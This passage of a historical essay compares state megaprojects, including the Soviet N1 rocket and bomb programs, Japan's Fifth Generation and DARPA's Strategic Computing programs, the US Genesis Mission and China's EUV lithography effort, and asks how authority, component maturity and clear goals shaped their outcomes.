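The designers therefore gave the rocket enough spare thrust to fly without four engines. If an engine failed, an automatic monitoring system called KORD shut it down along with the engine opposite, so that the rocket would not tip over. Because engines shut down in pairs, the N1 could survive two separate failures. The chance of no more than two failures among 30 such engines is about 99.7 percent, but only if one engine's failure doesn't affect the others.

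Checking that assumption required bolting down the complete first stage and firing it. Engineers did this with the second and third stages but never with the first, because a stand that size would have taken too much time and money. Korolev's deputy Leonid Voskresensky argued for the stand so fiercely that Korolev threatened to beat him with a stick. Voskresensky resigned in 1964. Chertok writes that he and others sympathized with Voskresensky but that nobody dared to side with him publicly.

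Other tests were missing too. Kuznetsov's early engines could be fired only once, so nobody could test an engine on the ground and then fly it. Factories delivered instruments to the flight rockets long before the test laboratories got theirs, and the first N1 went to the launch pad before the test bench for its combined electrical systems was ready.

These habits came from missile work. In a letter after the second failure, the commander of the Soviet missile forces pointed out that engineers usually used up 20 to 60 missiles in test flights before a design became reliable, but they could not do that with a Moon rocket.

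### Four flights

The first N1 took off on February 21, 1969. Almost at once, electrical interference made the engine monitor, KORD, detect a fault in a healthy engine, and it shut down that engine and the one opposite. Vibration then broke two small pipes, and the hot gas and kerosene that leaked from them caught fire 55 seconds into the flight. The fire burned through the insulation on a bundle of cables that carried both KORD's sensor signals and the rocket's alternating current. Current leaked into the sensor wires, KORD registered it as a fault in every engine, and at about 69 seconds it shut down the remaining 28. Each shutdown followed KORD's rules, and the mistake was running its wires beside a power line where a fire could reach them.

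On July 3, 1969, less than two weeks before Apollo 11 launched, an engine on the second N1 exploded just before liftoff. The rocket rose about 200 meters, lost nearly all its engines, and fell back, wrecking the launch pad. Kuznetsov's team blamed a piece of metal in the engine's oxygen pump. An engine specialist from Korolev's old bureau suspected that the pump's rotor had touched its casing, which would have meant that the engines were unfit to fly. Vasily Mishin, who had taken over after Korolev died in 1966, was unwilling to blame Kuznetsov because they had cleared the engines together. Glushko told a senior Party official that he did not believe the Kuznetsov team's explanation.

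The third N1, launched in June 1971, was the first on which all 30 engines ran properly. Their exhausts merged and twisted the rocket around its long axis several times harder than its steering nozzles could resist. It began to spin after 14 seconds and was lost by 50 seconds. Specialists had not predicted the effect, and they thought the first flight had escaped it only because two engines were off.

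Before the fourth flight, engineers added small steering engines to stop the spin. Kuznetsov was developing a sturdier main engine that could be fired on the ground and then flown. In September 1972 Sergei Afanasyev, the minister responsible for rockets, asked Chertok whether they should postpone the launch. Chertok said he feared only the engines, but had no official grounds to wait for the new ones. Kuznetsov had not withdrawn his guarantee of the old engines, and he worked for the aviation ministry. Neither he nor his minister would ask for a delay of a year and a half and take the blame for it. Chertok also argued that refitting the rocket would cost more than launching it, and that even a failure would teach them something.

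They launched it that November. It flew for 107 seconds, until about six seconds before the second stage was due to take over. The first analysis of its radio data found that the engines had worked normally until a sudden blow struck the bottom stage, but did not identify the cause.

Chertok calls the first failure the logical result of saving money on the test stand. That is convincing, since a full test firing would probably have broken the same pipes. But a test firing might well not have revealed the spin, which depended on how the exhausts behaved in flight.

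The government suspended the N1 in 1974 and put Glushko in charge of Korolev's old bureau. He immediately proposed a family of large rockets that burned kerosene with liquid oxygen. One of them, Energia, flew successfully twice in the late 1980s, and smaller versions of its engines later powered American Atlas rockets. Soviet engineers could evidently build such engines, but in the 1960s their leading engine designer had applied his skills to missiles.

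### The bomb under Beria

The Soviet atomic bomb project had looked very different. Its research began modestly. According to the New York Review of Books, a physicist wrote to Stalin in April 1942 that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics. Spies also sent Moscow a British report that a bomb was feasible, and Stalin authorized new research that September. But Holloway, in *Stalin and the bomb*, finds that the crash program started only after Hiroshima had shown that a bomb could be built.

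On August 20, 1945, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) put all work on the bomb under a Special Committee headed by Lavrenty Beria, who controlled the secret police. The Special Committee had its own account at the State Bank and set the program's budget, workforce and supplies. The head of the state planning agency was a member and had to create a department inside the agency to serve the committee. The committee had ten days to name the laboratories and factories it wanted to take over. No outside organization could interfere or ask for information without special permission. Beria also took charge of foreign intelligence on the bomb.

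Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director, "Ask for whatever you like", according to the Carnegie Corporation's (1995) summary of Holloway's research. Kurchatov's team exploded a plutonium bomb on August 29, 1949. According to a review of *Stalin and the Bomb*, the explosion tested the implosion design that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had passed to Soviet intelligence.

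### Did authority make the difference?

One man ran the bomb program, while several men fought over the N1. But the two programs differed in so many other ways that we can't conclude the difference in leadership explains why the bomb succeeded and the N1 failed.

The stolen bomb design is probably the most important difference. Los Alamos had spent most of its early effort on a plutonium gun that could not work, while Kurchatov knew from the start of the crash program that implosion worked. This removed much of the unforeseeable uncertainty from the design, but not from the rest of the job, because the Soviet Union was short of uranium and had to build an industry to process it. Korolev had no finished rocket to copy, only the general plan of Apollo.

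Money and authority are hard to separate. Glushko could defy a state commission partly because the armed forces were paying him for other work. If the N1 had been the country's first priority, he would have had fewer alternatives, even without an official as powerful as Beria in charge.

Fear also mattered. PBS reports that one of Beria's colleagues remembered his orders as a matter of life and death. Glushko and Korolev had both been prisoners under Stalin, but in 1962 Khrushchev tried persuasion with them during a visit to the country.

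The two programs also had different deadlines. The Soviet bomb came four years after the first American one and still counted as a triumph because it ended the American monopoly. The last N1 flew a little over three years after Apollo 11, but reaching the Moon second would have gained the Soviet Union much less than the bomb had, so the government had less reason to keep paying for repairs.

Even the claim that the bomb project had a single authority needs some care. A critical review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, objects that Holloway assumes Stalin made every key decision and gives Beria too little credit. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that much of the Russian material became available only after he had finished the book. Siddiqi regards the atomic project as an exception in Soviet science and the N1, with its quarrels, as more typical.

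The decisions inside the N1 program are better evidence about authority than the comparison with the bomb project. A director with Beria's powers could have given Kuznetsov the test facilities he lacked and held back the fourth rocket until the new engines were ready. But the test stand was missing partly because money was short and partly because Korolev accepted the risk himself, using his authority over his own rocket to overrule a deputy who rightly objected.

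## Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation: state attempts to assemble machine intelligence

In the early 1980s Japan and the United States each started a ten-year program to build intelligent machines. The N1's engineers had known what a Moon rocket had to do and which parts it needed, even though they couldn't make the parts work together, but nobody had a comparable list of parts for an intelligent machine. Both governments paid specialists to develop separate components, such as fast chips, parallel computers and reasoning software, and expected them to combine into something more general. The two programs are the closest historical precedents for assembling general capability out of narrow AI tools.

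### Japan's logic machines

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. The name counted four earlier generations of computer hardware, starting with vacuum tubes. The ministry set up an institute in Tokyo under the computer scientist Kazuhiro Fuchi, and Japanese computer companies lent it researchers. The government spent roughly $400 million over ten years.

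Fuchi's team chose logic programming. In a logic language such as Prolog, the programmer writes down facts and rules instead of step-by-step instructions, and the computer searches for whatever follows from them. Given a list of who is whose parent and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can find everyone's grandparents. The team hoped that computers could reason about almost anything if people wrote their knowledge in this form and the machines drew inferences fast enough. It planned to have many processors work at once to reach at least 100 million inferences a second, about a thousand times what existing computers could manage.

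The plan was unusually tidy because a logic language would be the interface between all the layers. Hardware designers would build machines to run it, and everyone writing reasoning or database software would use it.

But to run logic programming in parallel, the team had to give up much of what made it attractive. Suppose a Prolog program is looking for a route to a village and has one rule for the coast road and another for the mountain road. It tries the coast, reaches a dead end, goes back and tries the mountains. Hundreds of processors can't easily coordinate this backing up. The project's main language, KL1, therefore used "committed choice", in which the computer tests a short condition attached to each rule, picks one rule that passes, and discards the others for good. If it picks the coast road and that road is blocked, the program fails. Programmers could write the search themselves,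 but avoiding that work was the main benefit of logic programming.

By 1992 the institute had working parallel computers, the largest with 512 processors, an operating system for them, and experimental programs that proved theorems and reasoned about legal cases. The hardware and software worked together, but hardly anyone used them. Ordinary workstations had improved so quickly that companies had little reason to buy special hardware, and the ministry gave the software away. Faster inference hadn't brought general intelligence either. People still had to write the rules, and nobody knew how to write down most of what a person uses to recognize a face or follow a conversation.

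### DARPA's pyramid

Fear of the Japanese project helped the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the US military, get money from Congress for its own program. DARPA set out its plan in *Strategic Computing* (1983). In their history of the program, also titled *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) criticize how the agency ran it. DARPA commissioned their research but later withdrew its support.

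The plan arranged the work as a pyramid, in which each layer would make the next one possible:

1. Shared infrastructure, such as networks and a service that manufactured researchers' chip designs.
2. Microelectronics, especially faster chips.
3. Computer architecture, mainly machines with many processors.
4. AI software for vision, speech, written language and expert systems, which are programs that apply if-then rules taken from human specialists.
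5. Three military demonstrations: a land vehicle that drove itself for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots, and a battle manager for the Navy.

Above all of these stood the final goal, "a broad base of machine intelligence technology".

Two men with different ideas had shaped the plan. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and had helped design the internet's protocols, wanted to improve the lower layers and see what they made possible. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, insisted on the demonstrations because he thought Congress would pay only for products with delivery dates. The published plan included both Kahn's pyramid and a time line for Cooper. Roland and Shiman consider the two incompatible, because the time line fits the research to products chosen in advance, while the pyramid lets the products follow from whatever the research achieves.

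The targets were precise. The land vehicle was to cross 50 kilometers of open country at up to 60 kilometers an hour, scout a target and report back. DARPA's planners estimated that it would need an expert system that could apply 7,000 rules a second, while existing systems applied 50 to 100. Its vision system would need to execute 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, at least 250 times as many as the computers of the day could.

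DARPA spent almost exactly $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993. By late 1987 the program had 153 projects under way at 91 institutions.

### Three demonstrations

Cooper could not ask Congress to wait for the research, so DARPA began the demonstrations and the technology they depended on at about the same time, much as Groves had done. For the land vehicle, the demonstration even came before some of the research. Martin Marietta, the aerospace company that built the vehicle, had to show it driving in May 1985, but several of the research groups meant to supply its vision software did not get their contracts until that month or later. The company therefore bought most of the vehicle's components off the shelf. The vehicle followed a paved road for a kilometer at walking pace.

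Detecting the road was much harder than anyone had expected. Shadows, dirt on the pavement and low autumn sunlight glittering on polished pebbles all caused errors. One method of finding the road worked only on flat ground. The next handled hills but not curves, and a version that handled both was too slow for the onboard computers. In the summer of 1987 the vehicle crossed open country on a route it planned itself, and by November it could reach 20 kilometers an hour on a road and steer around trash cans at up to eight. But the Army had never asked for a robot vehicle and showed little interest in this one. DARPA canceled it in April 1988.

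The Pilot's Associate combined five expert systems, covering mission planning, the aircraft's condition, the surrounding situation, tactics, and communication with the pilot. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve and drew up a new mission plan in a simulator in March 1988. It took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of work, but DARPA expected faster computers to solve this problem.

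A less predictable difficulty was that the five systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, because each had its own objective. Lockheed's engineers responded with a "plan and goal graph", which the software used to infer what the pilot was trying to do. This counts against the idea that integration needs only a little of the knowledge in each specialist system, because here it also needed information about the pilot's purpose that none of the five had.

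The graph helped, but the software still could not recognize certain maneuvers or predict where they would lead, and the project faltered around 1991. That year the two Air Force officers running it wrote that it had often needed technology that did not exist, such as methods for reasoning under uncertainty and for checking that an expert system was correct.

The naval battle manager did best. Its developers set up a test room at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor that received the same data as the staff but was kept separate from real operations. Officers tried each version and told the developers what to change. The battle manager's first expert system tracked which ships were ready and helped assign them to missions. By 1987 it could do in 90 minutes what had taken the staff about 15 hours.

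Compartmentalization complicated work on a related system for aircraft carriers. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed it without security clearances, which many of them didn't want. They had to guess what the Navy's data looked like and invent some of their own. Twice a year they sent the Navy a new version, and the Navy removed everything secret before sending it back. This was awkward but workable, probably because naval staff also spent long periods in Pittsburgh explaining what they needed.

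### Why the parts stayed apart

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing "failed for want of connection". Some of their reasons are ordinary management failures. Kahn and Cooper both left in 1985, along with Lynn Conway, whom Cooper had hired to carry out the plan. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the program, none of which lasted long. Budget cuts hit the computer architecture work just as it was starting to produce results, and most of the research on new chip materials moved to President Reagan's missile defense program.

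Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, proposed that one contractor in each field collect the other contractors' software and build it into a single working system. For vision, that contractor was Carnegie Mellon. The contributing groups used different computers, programming languages and conventions, and their software had usually worked only in the laboratory. Carnegie Mellon's researchers soon found it easier to write what they needed themselves. A DARPA manager considered making the groups' funding depend on supplying usable software, but decided against it.

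The program's most general component was supposed to be an expert system that worked in any field once someone had supplied the knowledge. DARPA paid two companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to develop it. Teknowledge's product was late and could not be used for the demonstrations. At IntelliCorp, the lead researcher left in 1987, and the remaining researchers worked on separate pieces that no one combined.

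Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office that year, thought the problem was more fundamental. He believed expert systems succeeded through clever programming for particular cases and shared no general principle that a universal version could use. He compared pursuing AI with existing methods to rowing to the Moon, which no number of oarsmen could do. He cut the AI budget and moved money to parallel computing, which was progressing faster.

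Roland and Shiman's most interesting explanation is that nobody can plan how to connect parts that may never exist. They contrast this with Apollo, which had a well-specified goal and, they argue, components that were available or within reach.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the Manhattan Project also depended on parts that might never exist, such as the barrier for K-25. But Groves's engineers knew what the barrier had to do, so other people could design the pumps and pipes around it.

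Apollo's engineers could list what every wire between the rocket and the spacecraft carried. The land vehicle's designers had no such description of its parts, and in planning meetings they argued about where vision ended and reasoning began. One contractor wanted the reasoning software to make nearly all the decisions, with vision only supplying data. Carnegie Mellon's representative wanted to spread the decisions among several modules. The contractors had commercial reasons for their positions, since whoever got the larger module got more of the work. But nobody could settle the question by pointing to a known fact about how vision works.

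### What survived

Several narrow parts of the program did well. By its end, speech systems could recognize 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker in moderate noise, as the 1983 plan had promised. Researchers also met or exceeded the goals for understanding written language. The parallel computers worked, although they were hard to program and found few commercial buyers. John Alic notes in *Computer technology*, a 2003 review in Issues in Science and Technology, that Thinking Machines, the best-known of the companies DARPA supported, saw 90 percent of its machines go to federal agencies and defense contractors before it went bankrupt.

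The most celebrated success was DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, logistics planning software that DARPA added after the original plan. To move an army overseas, planners have to match units and supplies to ships, aircraft and ports, and a delay to one can disrupt the rest. DART let them quickly check whether a transport plan was feasible and revise it if it wasn't. US forces used it around the time of the 1991 Gulf War.

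DART's supporters have made remarkable claims about the money it saved. Roland and Shiman report, without endorsing it, a claim that DART's contribution to the war justified everything the program had spent on AI. A US Department of Commerce report went further and said that DART's use in the war had repaid all US government investment in AI over 30 years. In a third version, DART had offset 30 years of AI spending by DARPA alone by 1995.

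These sums differ, so all three claims could be true only if the savings exceeded the largest sum. Checking them would require an estimate of what the same deployment would have cost with the older planning methods, and people usually repeat the claims without one. DART was clearly useful, but the size of its savings is uncertain. It also handled only one kind of task, and the planners who used it already understood the military operation it served.

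Strategic Computing failed as an attempt to assemble machine intelligence from separately developed parts, and DARPA quietly dropped that goal around 1990 in favor of faster computers for scientific calculation. Alic thinks it would be misleading to call the program a failure, because it had so many aims and so few measures of success. That is reasonable if one judges it as a research fund.

### Management, components or the goal?

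If poor management was the main reason DARPA's program fell short of machine intelligence, a steadier program should have come much closer. Japan's program provides a rough test. Fuchi's institute kept to one technical approach for ten years, and its hardware and software worked together, but it still didn't produce a generally intelligent machine. The two programs used different technology, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that better management would have given DARPA better-connected components and not much more.

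Another possibility is that the components were immature. In *ARPA and SCI*, an essay on Roland and Shiman's book, Gwern argues that it was too early for many of the program's goals. But a component can be immature because it needs a faster computer or because it needs a new idea. If speed was the problem, the original designs should have started working as computers improved. Good Science Project points out that computers did improve about as quickly as DARPA's planners had hoped, but the general expert system and the all-purpose vision program did not follow.

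New ideas made more difference. Speech recognition improved partly because researchers began using statistical models, which learned from recordings how likely each sound was to belong to each word. Carnegie Mellon's researchers, who kept working on driving after the Army vehicle was cancelled, used neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. One of their vehicles reached 62 miles an hour on a highway in the 1990s. Roland and Shiman note that Strategic Computing had discounted neural networks.

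If the trouble was that nobody could specify the goal, DARPA should have succeeded on projects whose results it could test and failed on the others. This fits much of the record. It is easy to count the words a speech program gets right or the hours a naval staff saves, but hard to say when an expert system has become general. The land vehicle seems to be an exception, because it fell short even though DARPA specified its speed and range exactly. But those figures described only what the whole vehicle should do, not what its parts should be or what should pass between them.

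The best explanation therefore combines the last two. Some components needed ideas that nobody had yet, and without those ideas nobody knew how to divide intelligence into jobs for specialists. Bad management wasted money and time, but it probably didn't decide the outcome.

The ideas took decades to put into practice. DARPA (2026) describes an October 2025 demonstration in which Army engineers in Texas practiced breaching obstacles with a heavy vehicle from its off-road autonomy program. The general AI models of the 2020s took a different technical approach, using very large neural networks. A single model can handle language, images and computer code because it learns many of the connections between them during training, so an integrator does not have to specify an interface. Private companies developed most of these models, and newer state programs such as the Genesis Mission, a US effort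 to apply AI to science, can build on them.

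## Two programs now compared with the Manhattan Project

The Genesis Mission is a US government program to speed up scientific research with AI. President Trump created it on November 24, 2025, with an executive order that put the Department of Energy in charge. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The department and its laboratories grew out of that project. A few weeks later, Reuters reported on a secret Chinese program to build the most advanced kind of chipmaking machine. People who knew the program called it China's Manhattan Project.

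Trump was comparing his program with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, and his order does not copy Groves's organization. The people who spoke to Reuters were describing a program organized much more like Groves's.

### The goal and the platform

The best-known goal of Genesis comes from the Department of Energy's launch announcement, which promised to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The goal isn't in the order Trump signed, but McKenzie (2025) quoted it the day after the signing. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) nevertheless lists it among goals that officials added during the first year.

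Doubling in ten years means growing by about 7 percent a year, but it is harder to say what should grow. The order requires an annual report on publications, prototypes and measurable scientific advances, among other things. Publications are the easiest to count, but AI makes papers quicker to write whether or not it improves the research in them. By contrast, anyone could see whether Apollo had met Kennedy's goal of landing an astronaut on the Moon.

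To reach the goal, the department has to build an "American Science and Security Platform" that gives researchers access to:

- supercomputers at the national laboratories, and secure cloud computing
- foundation models for particular sciences
- AI agents that explore designs, evaluate experiments and automate routine steps
- software for simulation, prediction and design
- government, private and computer-generated datasets
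- robotic laboratories and production equipment.

A researcher looking for a stronger magnet, for example, might train a model on decades of federal measurements and use it to propose new alloys. A supercomputer would simulate the most promising ones, a robotic laboratory would make and test a few, and the results would go back into the data for the next round.

Trump set deadlines for the first steps, counted from the day he signed the order:

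| Deadline | What the Energy Secretary had to do |
|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 | List at least 20 scientific and technical challenges, which the president's science adviser would review and expand within 30 days |
| February 22 | Identify the computers, storage and networks available |
| March 24 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more |
| July 22 | Review robotic laboratories and factories that AI could direct |
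| August 21 | Seek to demonstrate an "initial operating capability" of the platform on at least one challenge |
| November 24 | Send the president the first annual report |

The department seems to have released its list of challenges on time. It announced 26 in February, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*, and said in July that it would expand the list to 33.

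The August deadline is harder to judge. FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals* reports that, as deadlines approached, the department promised to deliver "on an ongoing basis". Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and the mission's director, told FedScoop that his teams were preparing a minimum viable product, the simplest version that people can use. They had unveiled the platform by late November, and Wilkinson counts this among the year's achievements. Whether the platform met the deadline depends on what "initial operating capability" means, which the order doesn't define. The deadline would also be hard to miss, because the secretary only had to "seek" to demonstrate that capability, and only if there was enough money.

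Gil told Wilkinson that getting existing datasets into a form AI can use still required a huge amount of effort.

### Awards and commitments

In December 2025 the department announced $320 million for AI projects, mostly at its own laboratories (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, 2025). In March it launched an open competition for about $294 million (official notice, *The Genesis Mission*, 2026). Researchers submitted more than 5,000 proposals. Gil calls this a record for the department, about two and a half times the number its next largest competition drew (Axios, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026).

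On July 22 the department selected 278 projects, or about one proposal in 18. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The 342 institutions taking part include 157 companies, so most companies are partners in projects led by other institutions. The largest project will spend $60 million over three years on using AI to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply.

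Further awards brought the total to 297 by October 8. Twelve of the new ones went to larger "Phase II" projects, which share $159 million, or about $13 million each.

Most of the money that officials cite comes from outside these competitions:

- About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion. The Defense Department alone said in July that it was on track to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion later.
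- Industry partners have committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to AI models, and tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use.
- Japan and the Energy Department agreed in June on a $1 billion partnership to share information.

Adding these sums together would be misleading. E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* presents the federal commitments as part of an effort to steer research spending toward AI, so some of the $5 billion is probably money that would have gone to science anyway. The companies' share isn't all cash. Google, for example, pledged $40 million in tokens and cloud credits, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). If Google values these at the price its customers pay, the pledge will cost it less than $40 million.

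Money from Congress has been harder to get. For 2027, the White House requested $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, but both chambers rejected the request. A Senate draft in November allowed roughly $468 million for work related to Genesis. When Gil reviewed the first year for Wilkinson later that month, Congress had still not passed a final budget, so the department was operating at 2026 funding levels.

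Gil said the mission was making good progress but that funding limited its impact. He called it a "decade-long endeavor" that could not reach the intended scale unless Congress adopted it as its own. He has also asked Congress to write the mission into law, which matters for a ten-year program because a later president could cancel an executive order with another one.

### Does Genesis take money from other research?

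Some reports accuse Gil's office of diverting research funds to Genesis. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that Gil disputed this.

The administration's budget request gives his critics a good argument. The president asked for the $1.2 billion while proposing to cut the department's Office of Science, a major funder of basic research in the physical sciences, by 15 percent. The House Appropriations Committee proposed a 1 percent increase instead, AIP reported. The White House's senior science adviser said in July that federal research funding as a whole will also fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

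Gil and his critics could both be right. His office may not have moved money out of other programs, but the White House was proposing to shrink those programs and expand his. By November, the House had not accepted either the cuts or the expansion.

Liu (2026) warns in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that budget cuts could also hurt Genesis. AI models of nature need data that researchers must collect. One of the October projects, led by the University of California San Diego, will make a database of RNA structures five times larger so that researchers can train models on it. If laboratories do fewer experiments, later models will have less data to train on.

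### A research portfolio with a shared platform

Genesis researchers are working on separate problems, whereas Apollo's contractors all worked on parts of one mission. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives examples. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, is building a digital twin (a computer model that mirrors a real machine) of its experimental fusion device. Fermilab, a physics laboratory, is using AI to design microchips that can survive in space and under intense radiation. The University of California, Irvine, leads a project to map and manage underground reservoirs for geothermal energy.

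Genesis is very hard to ruin with a single mistake because its projects do not depend on one another. If Fermilab's chips fail, for example, the fusion model will be no worse. In contrast, one wrong switch was enough to cripple Apollo 13. But nobody has planned to combine the results of the 297 Genesis projects into anything larger, even if they all succeed.

Genesis's projects have no integrator and don't need one, but its platform needs one because it has to connect computers, data and models across 17 national laboratories and many outside partners. Gil comes closest to that role, but he has much less authority than Groves had. Trump's order makes the Energy Secretary responsible for the work inside the department and gives "general leadership" to the president's science adviser, who coordinates the other agencies. Those agencies take part only as far as their own missions and budgets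 allow.

Companies have even more freedom. In *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*, Host (2026) interviewed an executive at the technology firm Thoughtworks, who described an arrangement in which companies invest first and earn revenue later. Gil can't easily give orders to a donor, whereas Schriever could send a contractor technical orders because the Air Force was paying for the work.

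The order does call for interfaces, including standard descriptions of data, records of where the data came from, and standard agreements for sharing data and models. These are more like a wall socket than the wiring between the Saturn V and its spacecraft, because a researcher can connect to the platform without knowing what anyone else has connected. Gil calls his vision an "Internet of Science", which fits well because the internet's designers settled how computers would exchange messages and left other people to decide what to do with them. Robert Kahn, one of those designers, had similar hopes for the lower layers of DARPA's pyramid.

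Some parts of Genesis do have a testable product. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads a project to build one AI platform that can design and run particle accelerators at several laboratories, which will require its engineers to agree on interfaces. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), the program's main web page, also links to news of a $215 million effort to make quantum computers scientifically useful by 2028. That is probably the closest Genesis comes to a Moon landing, because it has both a machine and a deadline.

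Genesis has no single product, which makes it more useful in one way as evidence about AI tools. Each earlier megaproject pursued one goal, so it couldn't show how easily its method would transfer to another. Genesis offers the same platform to people working on more than 30 challenges, and the order requires the department to update the list every year. If the platform clearly sped up work on most of these challenges, that would be good evidence that a state can move its tools from one goal to another. It would be weaker evidence that the tools can be combined without broad human understanding, because the scientists on each project still choose the problem, divide it up and judge the results.

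### Narrow models and general ones

The planned platform includes many narrow tools, such as a model that predicts how an enzyme will behave and a digital twin of a fusion device. The foundation models for particular sciences are broader, but each covers only its own field.

The platform also relies on general models. The department promised its July award winners access to advanced AI models from industry partners, along with software for building agents. Google's $40 million gift consists partly of tokens, which researchers can use to run its models. These models can read papers, write code and operate the specialized software, so they can do much of the work of connecting the tools.

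The department's October announcement uses the label "Super Intelligence" throughout, whether a project is designing enzymes, improving the extraction of rare-earth elements or running accelerators, so the label doesn't help to distinguish the two kinds. The geothermal project's title describes a "multi-agent AI expert" for reasoning about what lies underground, which sounds more like a group of general models in narrow roles than a single-purpose tool.

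Genesis therefore resembles Drexler's 2025 proposal, in which large general models direct smaller specialists, more than it resembles a portfolio of purely narrow tools. Its success wouldn't show that a state can do without general models. Genesis also differs from proposals for a state project to build superintelligence, because it mostly takes its general models from companies that have already built them.

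The government may want to depend less on those companies. Bennet (2026) reports in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* that in August the department began asking researchers and companies for ideas on open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so a laboratory can run the model on its own computers and adapt it.

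### China's chipmaking machine

China's program has a single goal, to build an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and the most advanced ones use EUV light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and export controls have kept it from selling any to China.

In ASML's machines, a laser hits tiny drops of molten tin about 50,000 times a second and turns them into a hot plasma that gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum, and engineers have to focus it with mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70 percent of it. If the light bounces off 11 mirrors on its way to the silicon, the share that arrives is

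0.70¹¹ ≈ 0.020,

or 2 percent. With mirrors that reflect 65 percent, the share falls to 0.9 percent, and the light source has to be more than twice as powerful to make up for it. A small shortfall in one part therefore becomes a large problem for the team building another, just as the weight of the warhead determined the size of the Atlas missile.

A Reuters investigation published in December 2025 relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the project. They said that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early that year. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and could produce EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip. The team included former ASML engineers, who had reverse-engineered the company's machines.

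Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, coordinates a network of companies and state research institutes that employs thousands of engineers, according to the same investigation. Like Groves, it uses compartmentalization, a secrecy rule under which workers learn only what their own tasks require. It keeps its teams isolated from one another, and one source said they don't know what the others are working on. Some recruits used false names inside the laboratory.

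Isolating the teams makes the integrator's job harder. If the people making the mirrors can reach only 65 percent, those working on the light source need to know that their target has doubled. If the two teams can't talk, they have to rely on an integrator who understands enough about both to see the connection. Huawei may well have such people, but the program's secrecy makes that hard for outsiders to check.

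The Chinese government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028. People close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and manufacturers didn't sell chips made with the technology until 2019. In April 2025, ASML's chief executive said China would need many years to develop EUV technology. The Shenzhen prototype doesn't prove him wrong, because producing EUV light is much easier than printing a chip with it.

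China could still be much faster than ASML was, because its engineers know that the method works and some of them helped to develop it. Kurchatov's team had a similar advantage when it received the American design for an implosion bomb. The main obstacle Reuters described was the optics, which ASML buys from the German company Zeiss. Chinese engineers can take apart an ASML machine to see what the mirrors have to do, but they still need to learn how to make them.

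## What the programs share and where they differ

The table compares the programs. It also includes the Superconducting Super Collider (a giant particle accelerator) and the War on Cancer, two American programs that began with similar hopes. The costs of the Manhattan Project and Apollo come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), written during a debate about energy policy. Costs in parentheses are in 2008 dollars. A dash marks a total that is secret or hard to separate from other programs.

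| Program and goal | From decision to result | Cost at the time (2008 dollars) | Peak staff, or organizations involved | Integrator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project: atomic bomb | 3.5 years (1942–45) | $2.2 billion ($22 billion) | About 130,000 people | Groves, with Oppenheimer for the weapon | Succeeded |
| Soviet bomb project: atomic bomb | 4 years (1945–49) | — | — | Beria's committee, with Kurchatov | Succeeded |
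| Atlas: intercontinental missile | 5 years (1954–59) | — | — | Schriever's office and Ramo-Wooldridge | Succeeded after many test failures |
| Polaris: submarine missile | 5 years (1955–60) | — | — | Navy Special Projects Office | Succeeded |
| Apollo: Moon landing | 8 years (1961–69) | $19.4 billion ($98 billion) | About 400,000 people | Phillips's program office | Succeeded |
| N1: Moon landing | No landing in 10 years (1964–74) | 4.5 billion rubles | More than 500 organizations | Korolev, then Mishin | Four failed flights |
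| Fifth Generation: reasoning computers | 10 years (1982–92) | $0.4 billion (about $0.7 billion) | — | Fuchi's institute | Working computers, few users |
| Strategic Computing: machine intelligence | 10 years (1983–93) | $1 billion (about $1.6 billion) | 91 institutions | Nobody for long | Useful parts, goal dropped |
| Super Collider: particle accelerator | Canceled after 6 years (1987–93) | About $2 billion (about $3 billion) | About 2,000 people at the laboratory | The laboratory and the Department of Energy | Never finished |
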